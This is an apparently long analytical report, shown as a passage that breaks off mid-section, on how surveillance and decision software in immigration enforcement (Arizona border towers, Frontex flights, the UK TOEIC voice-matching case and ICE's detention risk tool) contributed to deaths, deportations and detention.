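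People had to watch the camera feeds from early surveillance towers. Companies such as Anduril and Google have since won government money by promising software that spots migrants automatically, The Intercept (2023) reports. Agents in the Border Patrol's operations room in Tucson receive live feeds from hundreds of motion sensors and from cameras hidden in trees, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. The software can show agents where someone is, but an agent has to go there and make the arrest.

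It is hard to tell how well this works. The government spent $429 million on border sensors between 1998 and 2005, and only 1% of the alarms led to arrests, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Nextgov's *The Problem With a ‘Smart’ Border Wall* (2019). As with ShotSpotter, an alarm isn't necessarily false because it leads to nothing. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) reports that after 15 years CBP still had not worked out how to measure success.

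A false alarm from a tower mostly wastes an agent's time. The harm that critics describe arises when people avoid the towers, and they would have even more reason to avoid one that recognised every walker. Better software and more careful review of alerts would therefore not solve this problem.

### A strategy of hostile terrain

The practice of pushing people away from easy crossings is older than the towers. In 1993 the Border Patrol lined up 400 agents along the Rio Grande at El Paso, and similar operations followed in other border cities. Federal officials predicted in their 1994 strategy, "prevention through deterrence", that people would give up or be "forced over more hostile terrain". They acknowledged in the same document that people crossing remote areas could be in "mortal danger". In 1997 Congress's auditors warned that deaths might increase if the strategy succeeded.

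The medical examiner in Tucson had handled about 12 migrant deaths a year before the strategy, and The Intercept reports that the number then rose to 155. Agents and fences came before the towers, so the towers cannot explain the whole increase. Boyce and Chambers (2021), in *The corral apparatus*, stress that the government ultimately aims to change people's behaviour, not to kill them. But officials foresaw the deaths and kept the policy.

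### Comparing bodies with sight lines

The main evidence about towers comes from *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2021), which examines SBInet, a network of towers and ground sensors southwest of Tucson. The government began SBInet in 2006 and cancelled it in 2011 after delays and poor results.

The researchers first mapped where people had found human remains before and after SBInet. They then identified the areas visible from the towers using a "viewshed" analysis, in which a computer uses the height of the land to find every point with a clear line of sight to a tower. Finally, they estimated how many calories a person would burn on different routes, using formulas from archaeology and military science that account for the slope, ground, vegetation, and the person's weight and walking speed.

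The researchers found a significant correlation between the locations of surveillance equipment, migration routes and human remains. In The Hill's *Democrats’ ‘smart border’ technology is not a ‘humane’ alternative to Trump’s wall*, three of them describe a "meaningful and measurable shift" in the remains towards routes that were outside the towers' view and much harder to walk. At least 1,267 people died trying to cross southern Arizona from 2006 to 2011, most of them from exposure. The researchers do not attribute all of these deaths to SBInet and say many factors contributed.

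More data would not fix one weakness of the method. Mountains are tiring to cross and also block the cameras' view, so anything that drives people into the mountains will also hide them from the towers, and a new fence in the valley could produce much the same map.

Congress passed the Secure Fence Act in 2006, the year SBInet began. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* compares deaths before and after the act and finds larger clusters afterwards, both near the new fencing and far from it. It concludes that the act led migrants to take more dangerous routes. Statistical models by the Arizona Daily Star also link fences and walls to deaths further from roads and towns. The newspaper found that bodies had turned up closer to the border over time as well, which is some evidence against the idea that people die because they walk further, though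 steep ground could exhaust them sooner.

The later paper *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2023) divides enforcement in Arizona into periods. These periods show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the towers.

| Period | What the government added |
|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | Agents and barriers concentrated in border cities |
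| 2000–2005 | More agents, walls and remote video cameras around smaller border towns |
| 2006–2013 | Fixed towers and checkpoints further inland, and more prosecutions for illegal entry |
| 2014–2020 | Family detention and new obstacles for asylum seekers |

Other evidence comes from the aid group No More Deaths, which leaves water in the desert and records how much people take. GIJN's *Mapping Migration Deaths with GIS Modeling* describes how Boyce and Chambers used the records from 2012 to 2015 to see which routes had become more popular, and found that people were moving into more rugged terrain. These records don't depend on finding bodies, but they also can't separate the effect of towers from that of patrols. Border Patrol arrests tend to fall in the zones where fixed towers go up too, but this could be because people walk around the towers or because they stay at home.

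There is strong evidence that enforcement as a whole pushes people onto deadlier routes. Surveillance towers probably contribute, since people trying to avoid arrest have the same reason to avoid cameras as patrols. It is unknown how many deaths the towers add.

### Heat, smugglers and the number of crossings

US officials often blame the deaths on the heat. Summer temperatures in southern Arizona regularly exceed 43°C, and exposure is the most common known cause of death. Chambers, Boyce and Martínez (2022), in *Climate impact or policy choice?*, tested this explanation by modelling how easily a person could keep cool at each place where people had found remains. Over time, the locations shifted towards higher, shadier places with less heat stress, the opposite of what one would expect if hotter ground were the main cause.

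The 2023 paper asked whether exertion explained the pattern better. It covered 2,744 deaths between 1990 and 2022 and used the equation for human heat balance, which in simplified form is

heat stored = heat the body produces − physical work done − net heat lost to the surroundings.

Walking uphill makes the body produce more heat, and hot, still air makes it lose less. The researchers converted these effects into a rise in body temperature for each metre walked, and added this up along a route from the border to each set of remains. Exertion explained more of the variation in the rise than air temperature did.

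This result is indirect because the body temperatures came from the equation, which already includes exertion and air temperature, rather than from measurements of the people who died. The analysis also used average temperatures along each route, so it could easily miss the effect of one extremely hot week in July. It is good evidence that difficult routes matter, but it cannot show how many of these people would have survived the same walk in cooler weather.

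CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, also points to smugglers. Its spokesman John Mennell said in an email, quoted in the Undark article republished on GIJN's site, that smugglers and criminal organisations put people at risk, for instance by encouraging them to ride on top of trains. Smugglers do leave people to die, but they also choose routes in response to enforcement, so blaming them does not rule out blaming the towers. An article on Social Science Space (2025) distinguishes the immediate "factual" cause of a migrant's death from the underlying "legal" causes. A migrant may die of dehydration after a guide leads them into the mountains, and the guide may have chosen that route because of a tower.

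The number of crossings is a more serious complication. Deaths can rise because more people cross, so researchers usually divide deaths by Border Patrol apprehensions. In southern Arizona, this rate rose from 43 deaths per 100,000 apprehensions in 2002 to 316 in 2020. But apprehensions are a poor substitute for crossings, because the rate also rises when agents catch a smaller share of the people who cross. If 100,000 people cross, 40 die and agents catch 40,000, the rate is 100 per 100,000. If people learn to avoid the towers and agents catch only 20,000, the rate doubles to 200 even though the journey is no more dangerous.

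This effect alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise, because the share of crossers caught by agents would have to have fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. Deaths have also stayed high when crossings were low. According to the ACLU of Arizona, CBP recorded about 1.6 million encounters along the whole south-west border in 2000, and at least 75 people died in Arizona. In 2025, there were roughly 443,600 encounters and at least 108 deaths. In 2026, searchers had found the remains of 73 people in Arizona by the summer, up from 59 at the same point a year earlier, according to CALÓ News. Some of those people may have died in earlier years.

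### Can a tower save someone?

Cameras used to find people for arrest can also find people who need water. CBP says the Border Patrol rescued about 5,000 people on the south-west border in the year to September 2020. The Border Patrol has also put up rescue beacons in the desert, which people can use to call for help. Plath's *An Elusive Viewshed* counts fifty in Arizona's western desert. Humane Borders, another group that leaves water in the desert, negotiated with the government in 2008 to have public safety communications equipment put on the observation towers.

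Rescues have saved some migrants' lives, but they depend on the person being within range or being willing to call the agents they have spent days avoiding. The Arizona Daily Star's *Death in the desert* reports that over one period from May to July, the Border Patrol's Tucson Sector rescued 14 migrants who needed medical care, while the remains of 126 were found. Radar that detects movement might also lose track of people who have collapsed, when they most need help.

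Whether surveillance towers save lives overall depends on how many people they deter from crossing. Suppose 10,000 people a year walk through an easy valley and 20 of them die. After towers go up, 2,000 people give up the journey, 4,000 still use the valley and 4,000 go through the mountains, where 1 in 100 dies. Even if faster rescue halves the death rate in the valley, 4 people die there and 40 die in the mountains, so deaths more than double. If 8,000 people gave up instead and the other 2,000 split evenly between the two routes, only 11 would die. The argument that deterrence saves lives depends on something like the second case. Deaths have continued in Arizona, which suggests that too few people give up, though nobody knows how many would have come without the towers.

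### Frontex flights and Libyan patrol boats

Frontex, the EU's border agency, watches the central Mediterranean with several planes and an unarmed Heron drone based in Malta, all operated by private companies. The aircraft send video to Warsaw. Yang and colleagues point out that specialists there monitor it, so the work is not fully automated. Eurosur, an information system that Frontex shares with EU states, supports this work with software that can detect and track vessels, pick out unusual behaviour and predict where a vessel will go. Frontex staff then decide whom to alert.

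Human Rights Watch (2022) and the research group Border Forensics investigated what happened after those alerts. Frontex released only 86 of the thousands of documents it had identified in response to their requests, so they reconstructed the flights themselves. According to Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity*, they bought tracking data for May 2020 to September 2022. A surveillance plane normally flies in straight, regular lines, so a sudden loop or U-turn suggests the crew has seen something. The researchers compared the tracks with records of interceptions, including Frontex's database and classified EU documents, and with accounts from survivors and rescue groups.

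They looked most closely at 30 July 2021. The drone's track suggests that it detected at least two boats that the Libyan coastguard later intercepted. The crew of the Sea-Watch 3, a charity's rescue ship, saw one of these interceptions by chance in Malta's search and rescue area. The ship was close by and ready to help, but Frontex had not alerted it.

Over the longer period, Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex flew more hours. Flight time did not correlate with the death rate at sea. The researchers also estimate that Frontex's aerial intelligence led to the interception of roughly 10,000 of the 32,400 people whom Libyan forces took back in 2021, or almost a third.

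The correlation with interceptions is not strong evidence on its own. More boats leave in calm weather, which also suits aircraft and patrol boats, so flights and interceptions could rise together even if the flights did not cause the interceptions. The reconstruction and Frontex's own incident records are more convincing, because they link particular sightings to particular interceptions. The lack of a correlation with deaths is harder to interpret. Many drownings go unrecorded, and flights could save some lives without the effect showing up in such incomplete data. Still, these figures do not support Frontex's claim that its surveillance saves lives.

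Frontex also replies that maritime law obliges it to alert the responsible coastal authorities when it finds people in distress. That rule is reasonable in most seas, since somebody has to coordinate a rescue. An interception also gets people off a dangerous boat. But Human Rights Watch argues that Frontex knows migrants face systematic abuse in Libya, and that human rights law forbids it to help send anyone back to torture. On this view, alerting the Libyan authorities is not enough, and may itself be wrong.

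The dispute over what counts as distress greatly affects how many boats Frontex sends a mayday for. A mayday reaches every vessel in the area, but Frontex sends one only when it sees an imminent risk to life. It sent 21 in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022, while its aircraft made 433 detections there in 2021 alone. Even if all 21 maydays had been sent in 2021, they would have covered fewer than 5% of that year's detections. Human Rights Watch wants Frontex to treat any overcrowded, unseaworthy boat on the open sea as in distress, which would cover far more of them, and says maritime law and the EU's own regulation already support this. Waiting for imminent danger is risky when the nearest ship may be hours away.

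### Who has to act on a detection

In November 2022 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal advocacy group, asked the International Criminal Court to consider European responsibility for crimes against humanity against migrants in Libya. The request is an accusation, not a ruling, and it covers far more than surveillance flights. Asking who knew about the danger and who could have acted makes it easier to identify the duties that follow from a detection.

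At sea, the people who know where a boat is are often not the people who can reach it. Frontex staff in Warsaw may have its location but no ship there, partly because the EU has withdrawn its own vessels from the area. The captain of a nearby rescue ship could help but may not know about the boat. Frontex can radio the captain, so it should be responsible for alerting everyone close enough to help, even if Malta or Italy has to coordinate the rescue. Human Rights Watch would go further and have the EU send ships where it sends aircraft, and keep the aircraft over a boat until help arrives. Keeping the aircraft there would also leave a record of what happened.

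In the Arizona desert, the Border Patrol has cameras to spot people in distress and trucks to reach them. If an agent sees someone fall and not get up, it is hard to think of a good reason not to send help. Responsibility is harder to judge when nobody opens the alert. An agency that receives a hundred alarms for each arrest cannot treat every one as an emergency, but it chose the system and decided how many people would watch the screens. It should at least be able to say afterwards which alerts nobody checked and whether anyone died near those locations.

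Surveillance never detects most of the people who die on the routes that Chambers and colleagues mapped, so agents have no alert to act on. Any duty to these people has to fall on the officials who decide where the towers go. Those officials can use the same kind of maps to predict which routes people will take to avoid the towers, and could put water and beacons there before the towers start operating.

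## The British English-test case: visas cancelled after voice recognition

People can also lose the right to live in a country because of software. In 2014 the British government began cancelling the visas of people whom an American testing company had accused of cheating in an English test. The company had used voice recognition software, and two people had checked every match. By March 2019 the government had forcibly removed more than 2,400 people with suspect tests. Many of the accused had cheated, but nobody knows how many were innocent.

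### Fake candidates on film

Many foreigners who wanted to study or stay in Britain had to pass an approved English test. One option was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which the non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran through local test centres. On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage from two centres. *DK and RK* (2022), a leading Upper Tribunal ruling on the affair, describes whole rooms of candidates stepping aside so that better English speakers could take the exam for them. An invigilator also read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. Clients paid £500 for a "guaranteed pass", and the stand-ins, known as proxies, received £50 per exam.

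The fraud went well beyond those two centres. Courts had convicted 25 organisers by April 2019, according to *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. One gang controlled three colleges in Manchester and charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180.

### One voice under many names

After the broadcast, the Home Office asked ETS to check every TOEIC result since 2011. Candidates record their answers in the speaking test, so ETS could search for the same voice under different names, which would suggest that a professional proxy had taken the tests. Its software found possible matches in 58,464 of 66,471 tests, including some of the 8,013 taken abroad.

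Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS labelled a test "invalid" when it regarded the evidence of a proxy as certain. It used "questionable" when it had weaker grounds for suspicion, such as a large number of invalid tests at the same centre. The National Audit Office gives these results for the 58,458 tests in Britain:

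| ETS's label | Tests | Share | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | Visa cancelled, no retest |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | Visa left in place, but a new test and an interview needed to extend it |
| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% | Result accepted |

The National Audit Office says the first two groups together made up 97% of British tests, though the counts come to about 96%. Test-takers were seldom cleared because a listener doubted the match: listeners must have doubted at least 16,700 British tests, even if every foreign test was among the doubtful matches, yet ETS cleared only 2,222 British tests. ETS also changed some labels to fit the pattern at the test centre, and the Home Office could not say how many were changed.

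The scores support the accusation of mass cheating. About 92% of the speaking tests classed as invalid had scores typical of fluent speakers, compared with 28% of the cleared ones.

### From a list of names to a cancelled visa

Home Office staff checked the names on ETS's list against their own records. The department then cancelled the visas of the people with invalid tests whom it could identify, refused their pending applications and told them to leave immediately. It did not let them retake the test, because it assumed they had all used deception.

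The listeners had only judged whether two recordings contained the same voice. They knew nothing else about the student and had no say over the visa. The Home Office officials who did checked the student's identity, but not whether the student had cheated. Nobody reviewed the whole case before the cancellation, so in practice ETS's label determined the decision.

The Home Office was also poorly equipped to judge the label. Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in voice recognition. The department did not commission an expert report for another two years. APPG on TOEIC (2019), a report by a group of MPs who support the accused students, adds that officials met experts confidentially in August 2014 and asked whether the evidence needed to be "shored up". The experts wanted more information from ETS but never received it.

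Students with questionable tests were supposed to keep their visas for the time being. But the MPs' group heard that the Home Office had sent universities lists that did not distinguish these students from those with invalid tests. According to this evidence, most universities expelled everyone on their list because they feared losing their licences to sponsor foreign students. Students without a sponsor could then lose their visas anyway.

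Home Office records show that at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable tests had left Britain by March 2019. Of these, 7,206 left voluntarily, the department forcibly removed 2,468, and border officers refused to readmit 391. Some may have left for reasons unrelated to the test.

### Leaving the country in order to appeal

Many of the accused had no right to appeal from inside Britain. Some could appeal only after leaving, and others could not appeal at all. They could ask for judicial review, but a judge would then normally decide whether officials had acted lawfully, not whether the student had cheated.

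Mrs Justice Heather Williams recounts one such case in the High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026). In December 2014 the Home Office refused Naveed Khan's application to stay because of an invalid test. A tribunal refused him permission for a judicial review because he could appeal from abroad. He went to Pakistan in June 2017, appealed, and gave evidence by video link two years later. The appeal judge believed him and found that he had taken the test himself. Khan returned to Britain, and in 2022 the Home Office approved his citizenship application. By then he had spent four and a half years without permission to live or work in Britain. His solicitor says that his family in Pakistan shunned him and that his marriage broke down because of the accusation.

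The Court of Appeal accepted appeals from abroad as adequate in 2015, but in December 2017 it ruled that they were not an effective remedy for these accusations, because so much depended on a judge hearing the student speak. Lawyers told the National Audit Office that students abroad struggled to instruct British lawyers and find witnesses, and that the courts lacked reliable video equipment. At least 8,000 people had left within two years of the Home Office flagging their tests, so the ruling probably came too late for most of them.

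The Home Office could have let accused students stay until a tribunal had heard their cases. Some cheats would have gained extra months or years in Britain, and the tribunals would have needed more judges, but the government could still have removed the cheats after their hearings.

### Two ways to accuse an honest candidate

An honest candidate could receive an invalid result through two kinds of error. The software and the listeners might mistake the candidate's voice for someone else's, or they might correctly recognise a proxy's voice on a recording labelled with the candidate's name.

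| | Mistaken voice | Misfiled recording |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The checkers hear two people as one | A proxy's recording carries an honest candidate's name |
| Whose voice is on the recording? | The candidate's | A stranger's |
| What could reveal the error | Comparing the recording with the candidate's voice | Records of who made the recording, where and when |

The listeners could catch the first error but not the second, because a stranger's voice on a student's recording could mean either that the student had paid a proxy to take the test or that the recording had been misfiled. Khan accepted that the voice on the recording attributed to him was not his, but the judge still believed that he had taken the test.

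### How reliable were the software and the listeners?

Philip Harrison, a voice expert whom the National Union of Students commissioned in 2015, thought the software might have misjudged between 1% and 20% of recordings. He put the typical error rate of human checks at up to 30%. If the listeners missed 30% of the software's mistakes, and the software was wrong about 20% of the recordings, the number of invalid tests that were really honest would be about

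33,663 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 2,000.

This agrees with Harrison's upper estimate of 2,000 people. The calculation assumes that a voice that confuses the software is no more likely than any other to confuse a human listener. If similar-sounding voices confuse both, the number could be higher. Harrison also found that half of the few recordings he heard were too poor for voice recognition.

Peter French, the expert the Home Office hired in 2016, reached a much lower figure. ETS had tried voice recognition on another of its English tests and found an error rate of 2%, and French assumed the same rate for TOEIC. He reasoned that the listeners would have removed most of the errors, since they had rejected 42% of the matches and could use more features of speech than the software. By that reasoning, well under 1% of the accused would be innocent, or fewer than about 340 tests.

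The 42% figure is less reassuring than it looks. It may mean that the listeners were very cautious, as French thought, or that the software made far more mistakes on TOEIC recordings than in the earlier trial. ETS could have told these explanations apart by testing the process on recordings of known speakers, but it ran no such trial for TOEIC. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

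The marks offer a partial check. A proxy should speak good English, yet the National Audit Office found 100 invalid speaking tests with scores too low for study in Britain. The Home Office replied that some visas, such as those for civil partners, required only a low score. That could explain why someone would accept a low score, but it is still strange to pay a proxy who speaks poor English. ETS also cleared only 93 people with the very highest scores, while a comparable test had a cluster of top scorers. The accused may therefore have included some honest and very fluent candidates.

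### Could the recordings have had the wrong names?

The argument that recordings were misfiled rests on how ETS and its test centres handled them. Computer experts told a tribunal in 2016 that the files lacked data showing when and where they were made, and that the file names did not explicitly link recordings to candidates. The system also relied on the honesty of test centre staff, some of whom were criminals.

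One method of cheating could have implicated honest candidates. Some centres had proxies take the test in a hidden room while the candidates took it in the official room, then submitted only the proxies' answers. A candidate who did not know about this could have answered every question themselves and still had a stranger's voice on file.

The data contained mistakes. ETS listed some 6,000 people as UK nationals, but the Home Office could not confirm that any of them were British citizens. One student told the National Audit Office that the Home Office had recorded his test in Leicester, when he had sat it in London. He had bank records that put him in London, but was told he could have used a proxy there. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the files, but they do not show that ETS attached the wrong voice recording to anyone's name.

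Peter Sommer, a digital forensics expert, told the APPG on TOEIC in 2019 that nobody should base a decision solely on ETS's files. He was more cautious in *DK and RK*, where he accepted that he had described what could go wrong but had no evidence that it had happened. He thought accidental errors were very unlikely, and that candidates would notice if someone else took the test for them, for instance because the cursor would move by itself. He said any false entries were probably deliberate, perhaps because a centre wanted to improve its results.

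### How the tribunals came to trust the evidence

In April 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, examined the voice evidence in *SM and Qadir*. The judges found "multiple frailties" in it and ruled that it was only just strong enough to require a response from the accused. The two students gave believable accounts, and the Home Office failed to prove that they had cheated. The judges had heard from Harrison, but the Home Office's main witnesses were officials without expertise in voice recognition.

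Later that year another student, known as MA, lost in the same tribunal. The judges acknowledged "enduring unanswered questions" about ETS's systems but found the student's account demonstrably false. They also rejected the idea that good English proves innocence, because a fluent speaker may still cheat out of fear of failure or lack of time.

In *DK and RK*, in March 2022, the Upper Tribunal took a much more favourable view of the evidence. It called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable", though the judges added that they did not mean "conclusive", and it saw no proper basis for putting the false positive rate above 3%. The judges also saw little risk of misfiled recordings. They reasoned that a respected testing company was unlikely to have muddled its records, and that only candidates and test centres working together had a motive to submit a proxy's answers.

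The argument about motive is persuasive, because a gang that sold passes had little reason to give one to somebody who had not paid. The argument from ETS's reputation is weaker. In February 2022, after the hearings had ended, the BBC reported that ETS staff had found organised cheating almost two years before *Panorama* did. The staff said managers had blocked efforts to close some centres for fear of losing fees, according to EIN's *Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) delivers latest verdict on TOEIC scandal* (2022).

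The judges also relied on a high base rate, although they did not use that term. Thousands of people had certainly cheated, so an accusation against one more candidate was already plausible. This reasoning is sound, but judges need to be careful when they use the share of invalid tests at a centre as further evidence against a candidate who sat the test there. That share comes from the same voice checks, so a problem with the centre's recordings could affect both the share and the candidate's own result. Convictions, searches and undercover footage are better corroboration.

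The Home Office has to prove only that a student probably cheated, so evidence can be strong enough to decide each case and still lead to findings against many innocent people. If 3% of the 33,663 "invalid" labels were wrong, each label would comfortably meet that standard, but about 1,000 of the tests would have been honest. After *DK and RK*, a student who simply denies cheating is very unlikely to win.

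In *Varkey and Joseph* (2024), the Upper Tribunal considered new evidence about hidden rooms. It accepted that some centres had used them and that staff could have swapped a candidate's recording without the candidate knowing. But it found little evidence that this had happened, and said that judges must decide what is probable rather than merely possible. It therefore kept to the conclusions of *DK and RK*. It also compared the case with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful prosecutions. The tribunal had seen no evidence of similar faults at ETS, according to the Home Office's guidance for officials who handle these cases, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026).

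### What a successful appeal proves

By March 2019, people with suspect tests had brought about 12,500 appeals in the First-tier Tribunal. They won 3,714 and lost 5,563, a success rate of 40% in the appeals that judges heard. The rate was 44% among people with invalid results. Many may have won for reasons other than beating the cheating accusations, although EIN repeats the BBC's description of the 3,700 or so winners as having beaten them.

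The Home Office analysed 385 cases it had lost up to September 2016. In 17% of them, the judge accepted that the person had taken the test honestly. In another 57%, the department had failed to prove cheating, which left open whether the person had cheated. The department lost the rest on family life, procedural errors and other grounds.

Family life mattered more in the appeals over time, since many of the accused married or had children in Britain. In May 2018 judges decided 28 of these appeals and allowed 18. Almost all of the people who won had a British child or spouse.

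A judge can find that someone cheated and still allow the appeal on human rights grounds. The Home Office's *Implementing appeals* (2026) instructs officials to give that person 30 months' permission to stay, but on a slower, ten-year route to settlement. If the judge clears someone of cheating but rejects the human rights claim, that person gets six months to apply for another visa or leave, provided the alleged cheating was the only reason for the original refusal.

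The appeal figures therefore cannot show how many of the accused were innocent. A lost appeal does not prove guilt beyond doubt either, and thousands of people left the country without a hearing. The experts' estimates, from under 340 to about 2,000, cover errors in matching voices but not misfiled recordings. The National Audit Office concluded that large-scale cheating had probably taken place but that it was hard to estimate how many people ETS had wrongly accused. Its head, Amyas Morse, said the Home Office should have been as vigorous in protecting innocent people as in pursuing cheats, "however small a proportion they might be" (National Audit Office press notice).

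### When no tribunal has decided

In June 2026 the High Court ruled in claims for damages by Khan and two Bangladeshi men, Ashiqur Rahman and Mosaraf Hossain. The Home Office wanted to argue in its defence that all three had cheated. Khan and Rahman had already won appeals on that question in 2019, and the Home Office had not challenged the decisions. The judge therefore applied issue estoppel, a rule that stops a party from reopening a question that a court or tribunal has already decided between the same parties, and found that *DK and RK* and *Varkey and Joseph* did not justify an exception.

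The Home Office had also found that Khan did badly in the listening and reading parts of another TOEIC he took ten days before the disputed speaking test. The judge agreed that this was relevant, but the department could have used it at his appeal. Issue estoppel can protect a cheat whom a tribunal wrongly believed, but without it the Home Office could keep using old records to reopen cases against people it had failed to prove guilty.

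Hossain lost because no tribunal had decided his case. His university had removed him from his degree course in 2014 over a TOEIC certificate that he had never used in a visa application. In 2019 the Home Office changed its policy for people in this position and gave him permission to stay the day before his appeal hearing, which left the tribunal with no power to hear the appeal. Hossain went to the hearing anyway, hoping to clear his name. The High Court found that the Home Office had a good reason for granting him permission, but the department can still accuse him of cheating when it defends against his claim.

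Another Bangladeshi student, Mohammad Ismail Hossain, had no right of appeal when the Home Office refused his application in 2016. A judge upheld the refusal as reasonable the following year, and the Home Office later argued that this had settled whether he cheated. In the Upper Tribunal's *Hossain v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), Judge Blum rejected that argument because no judge had decided the question. The evidence against Hossain is substantial. ETS had labelled 23 of the 25 speaking and writing tests at his centre on the day of his test invalid, and a month earlier its auditors had seen 50 candidates logged on there with only six people in the room. Judge Blum nevertheless allowed his challenge to the Home Office's refusal to treat his human rights claim as a fresh one. Treating it as fresh would have given him a right of appeal.

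The Home Office's April 2026 guidance protects people whose cases no court or tribunal has decided. Officials may not use the alleged cheating to certify such a person's human rights claim as "clearly unfounded", a step that can prevent an appeal from inside Britain. The Home Office's reason is that the applicant "must have the right to challenge the allegation".

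## Detention, arrest requests and cancelled student records in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has relied on software in decisions that took away people's freedom or their right to study. It changed a detention tool so that the tool could no longer recommend release. It asked jails to hold people because of database searches, one of which flagged an American citizen as deportable. In 2025 it cancelled the records of thousands of foreign students after finding the students' names in a crime database, sometimes because of charges that prosecutors had dropped years earlier. ICE staff could have overruled the software in all of these cases.

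### A risk score that could not lead to release

ICE can often choose whether to detain someone it wants to deport or release them until their hearing. The person has to convince an officer that they are not dangerous and will turn up. In 2013 ICE began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide. Officers entered information about the person, and the program rated how dangerous the person was and how likely to abscond.

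At first the program could recommend release, release on bond (money that people lose if they miss a hearing), detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York cited data suggesting that ICE removed the bond option around 2015 and the release option around 2017. After that, even when it rated someone low risk on both counts, the program recommended detention or referred the case to a supervisor.

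ICE told the court that officers could depart from the program's recommendation and that a supervisor made the final decision. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs to see what officers in the New York area had decided.

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13,532 | 6,788 |
| Released | 2,227 (16%) | 109 (under 2%) |
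| Offered bond | 1,719 (13%) | 4 (under 0.1%) |
| Cases rated low risk for both danger and flight | 874 | 322 |
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |

*Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a page by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which brought the lawsuit, reports that the share of low-risk people released fell from 47% to 3%, but only the first figure includes bonds. With bonds included in both, the share fell from 47% to just under 4%.

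Even before June 2017, officers detained 53% of the low-risk group without bond, so a low-risk rating did not guarantee release. The group was also small, and most of the people affected by the change had higher ratings. In the later period, the office released or offered bond to 113 people. If it had continued to do so for the same share of everyone it arrested, the number would have been about 1,980.

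ICE denied that it had a policy against release. William Joyce, the deputy director of its New York office, said officers considered each person individually and mostly arrested people who had been in trouble with the police. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved someone with a conviction or a pending criminal charge. Joyce also said more of the people ICE released nationwide were missing their hearings.

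Judge Alvin Hellerstein answered that ICE had not shown a sudden change in either of these around 2017, and that arrests of people without a criminal background had increased. The drop in releases among low-risk people also counts against ICE's argument. ICE's own program had rated them as little danger and unlikely to flee, yet their chances of release fell almost as steeply as everyone else's.

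ICE also pointed out that the program was referring more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein said this did not explain why refusals had risen so sharply. The people making these decisions were releasing almost nobody, which suggests that more human judgment would not have helped.

ICE had decided what the program could recommend before anyone entered a detainee's details, so better risk scores would not have helped. A detainee can challenge a wrong score by showing that the facts behind it are false, but here someone with a correct, favourable score would still stay in jail.

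### A settlement that changed little

The lawsuit is named after Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian man living in New York with his family. ICE arrested him on 30 January 2020, eight days after he had pleaded guilty to drink-driving for the second time. He did not appear before an immigration judge until 24 February, and in March the judge refused him bond because of his driving record. He might well have stayed in detention under a fair policy, but others would not have. About 40% of detainees who got a full bond hearing won release, according to the lawsuit, but ICE's first decision had already kept them in jail for weeks or months.

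On 31 March 2020, Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE had to reconsider cases that no immigration judge had heard, but the order did not directly free anyone. ICE appealed, then withdrew the appeal that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

The two sides settled in 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a press release from the legal aid group that sued alongside the NYCLU, lists the terms. ICE must consider release in every case the settlement covers, including with conditions such as bond or remote monitoring. Officers must consider disabilities and other vulnerabilities, take into account what a person can afford when setting bond, and document their assessment. ICE must also train its officers and regularly send data to the plaintiffs'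 lawyers.

Even fewer people were getting out, according to the data. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and offered bond to 0.4%, Newsday reports. President Biden was in office for nearly all of this period, so the practice outlasted the administration that started it. The plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds from January 2024 to February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back in Effect in New York*.

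In the summer of 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply. The lawyers could prove the violation because they received the numbers under the settlement. The case was still open in July 2026.

ICE still uses risk classifications to explain where it holds people. According to a ruling published by Legal Services NYC (2025), ICE told the court that a man's "risk classification" had "mandated" his move to a county jail because of an assault charge, but gave no details of the classification or the charge. In *Hernandez v. McElroy* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the government listed risk classification as one of several factors in choosing a jail. Neither document names the program,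 so these classifications may come from a different system.

### How a database search can flag a citizen

A detainer is a request from ICE to a local jail to hold someone past their release date so that ICE can collect them, which is easier and safer than finding them later at home or on the street. The jail has no other reason to hold the person by then, so the extra time counts as a new arrest. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution therefore requires probable cause, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that ICE can deport the person.

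ICE often looked for that evidence in databases. *Gonzalez v. ICE* began after the agency flagged Gerardo Gonzalez, an American citizen, as deportable and tried to detain him without probable cause, according to Immigration Impact, a website that covers immigration policy.

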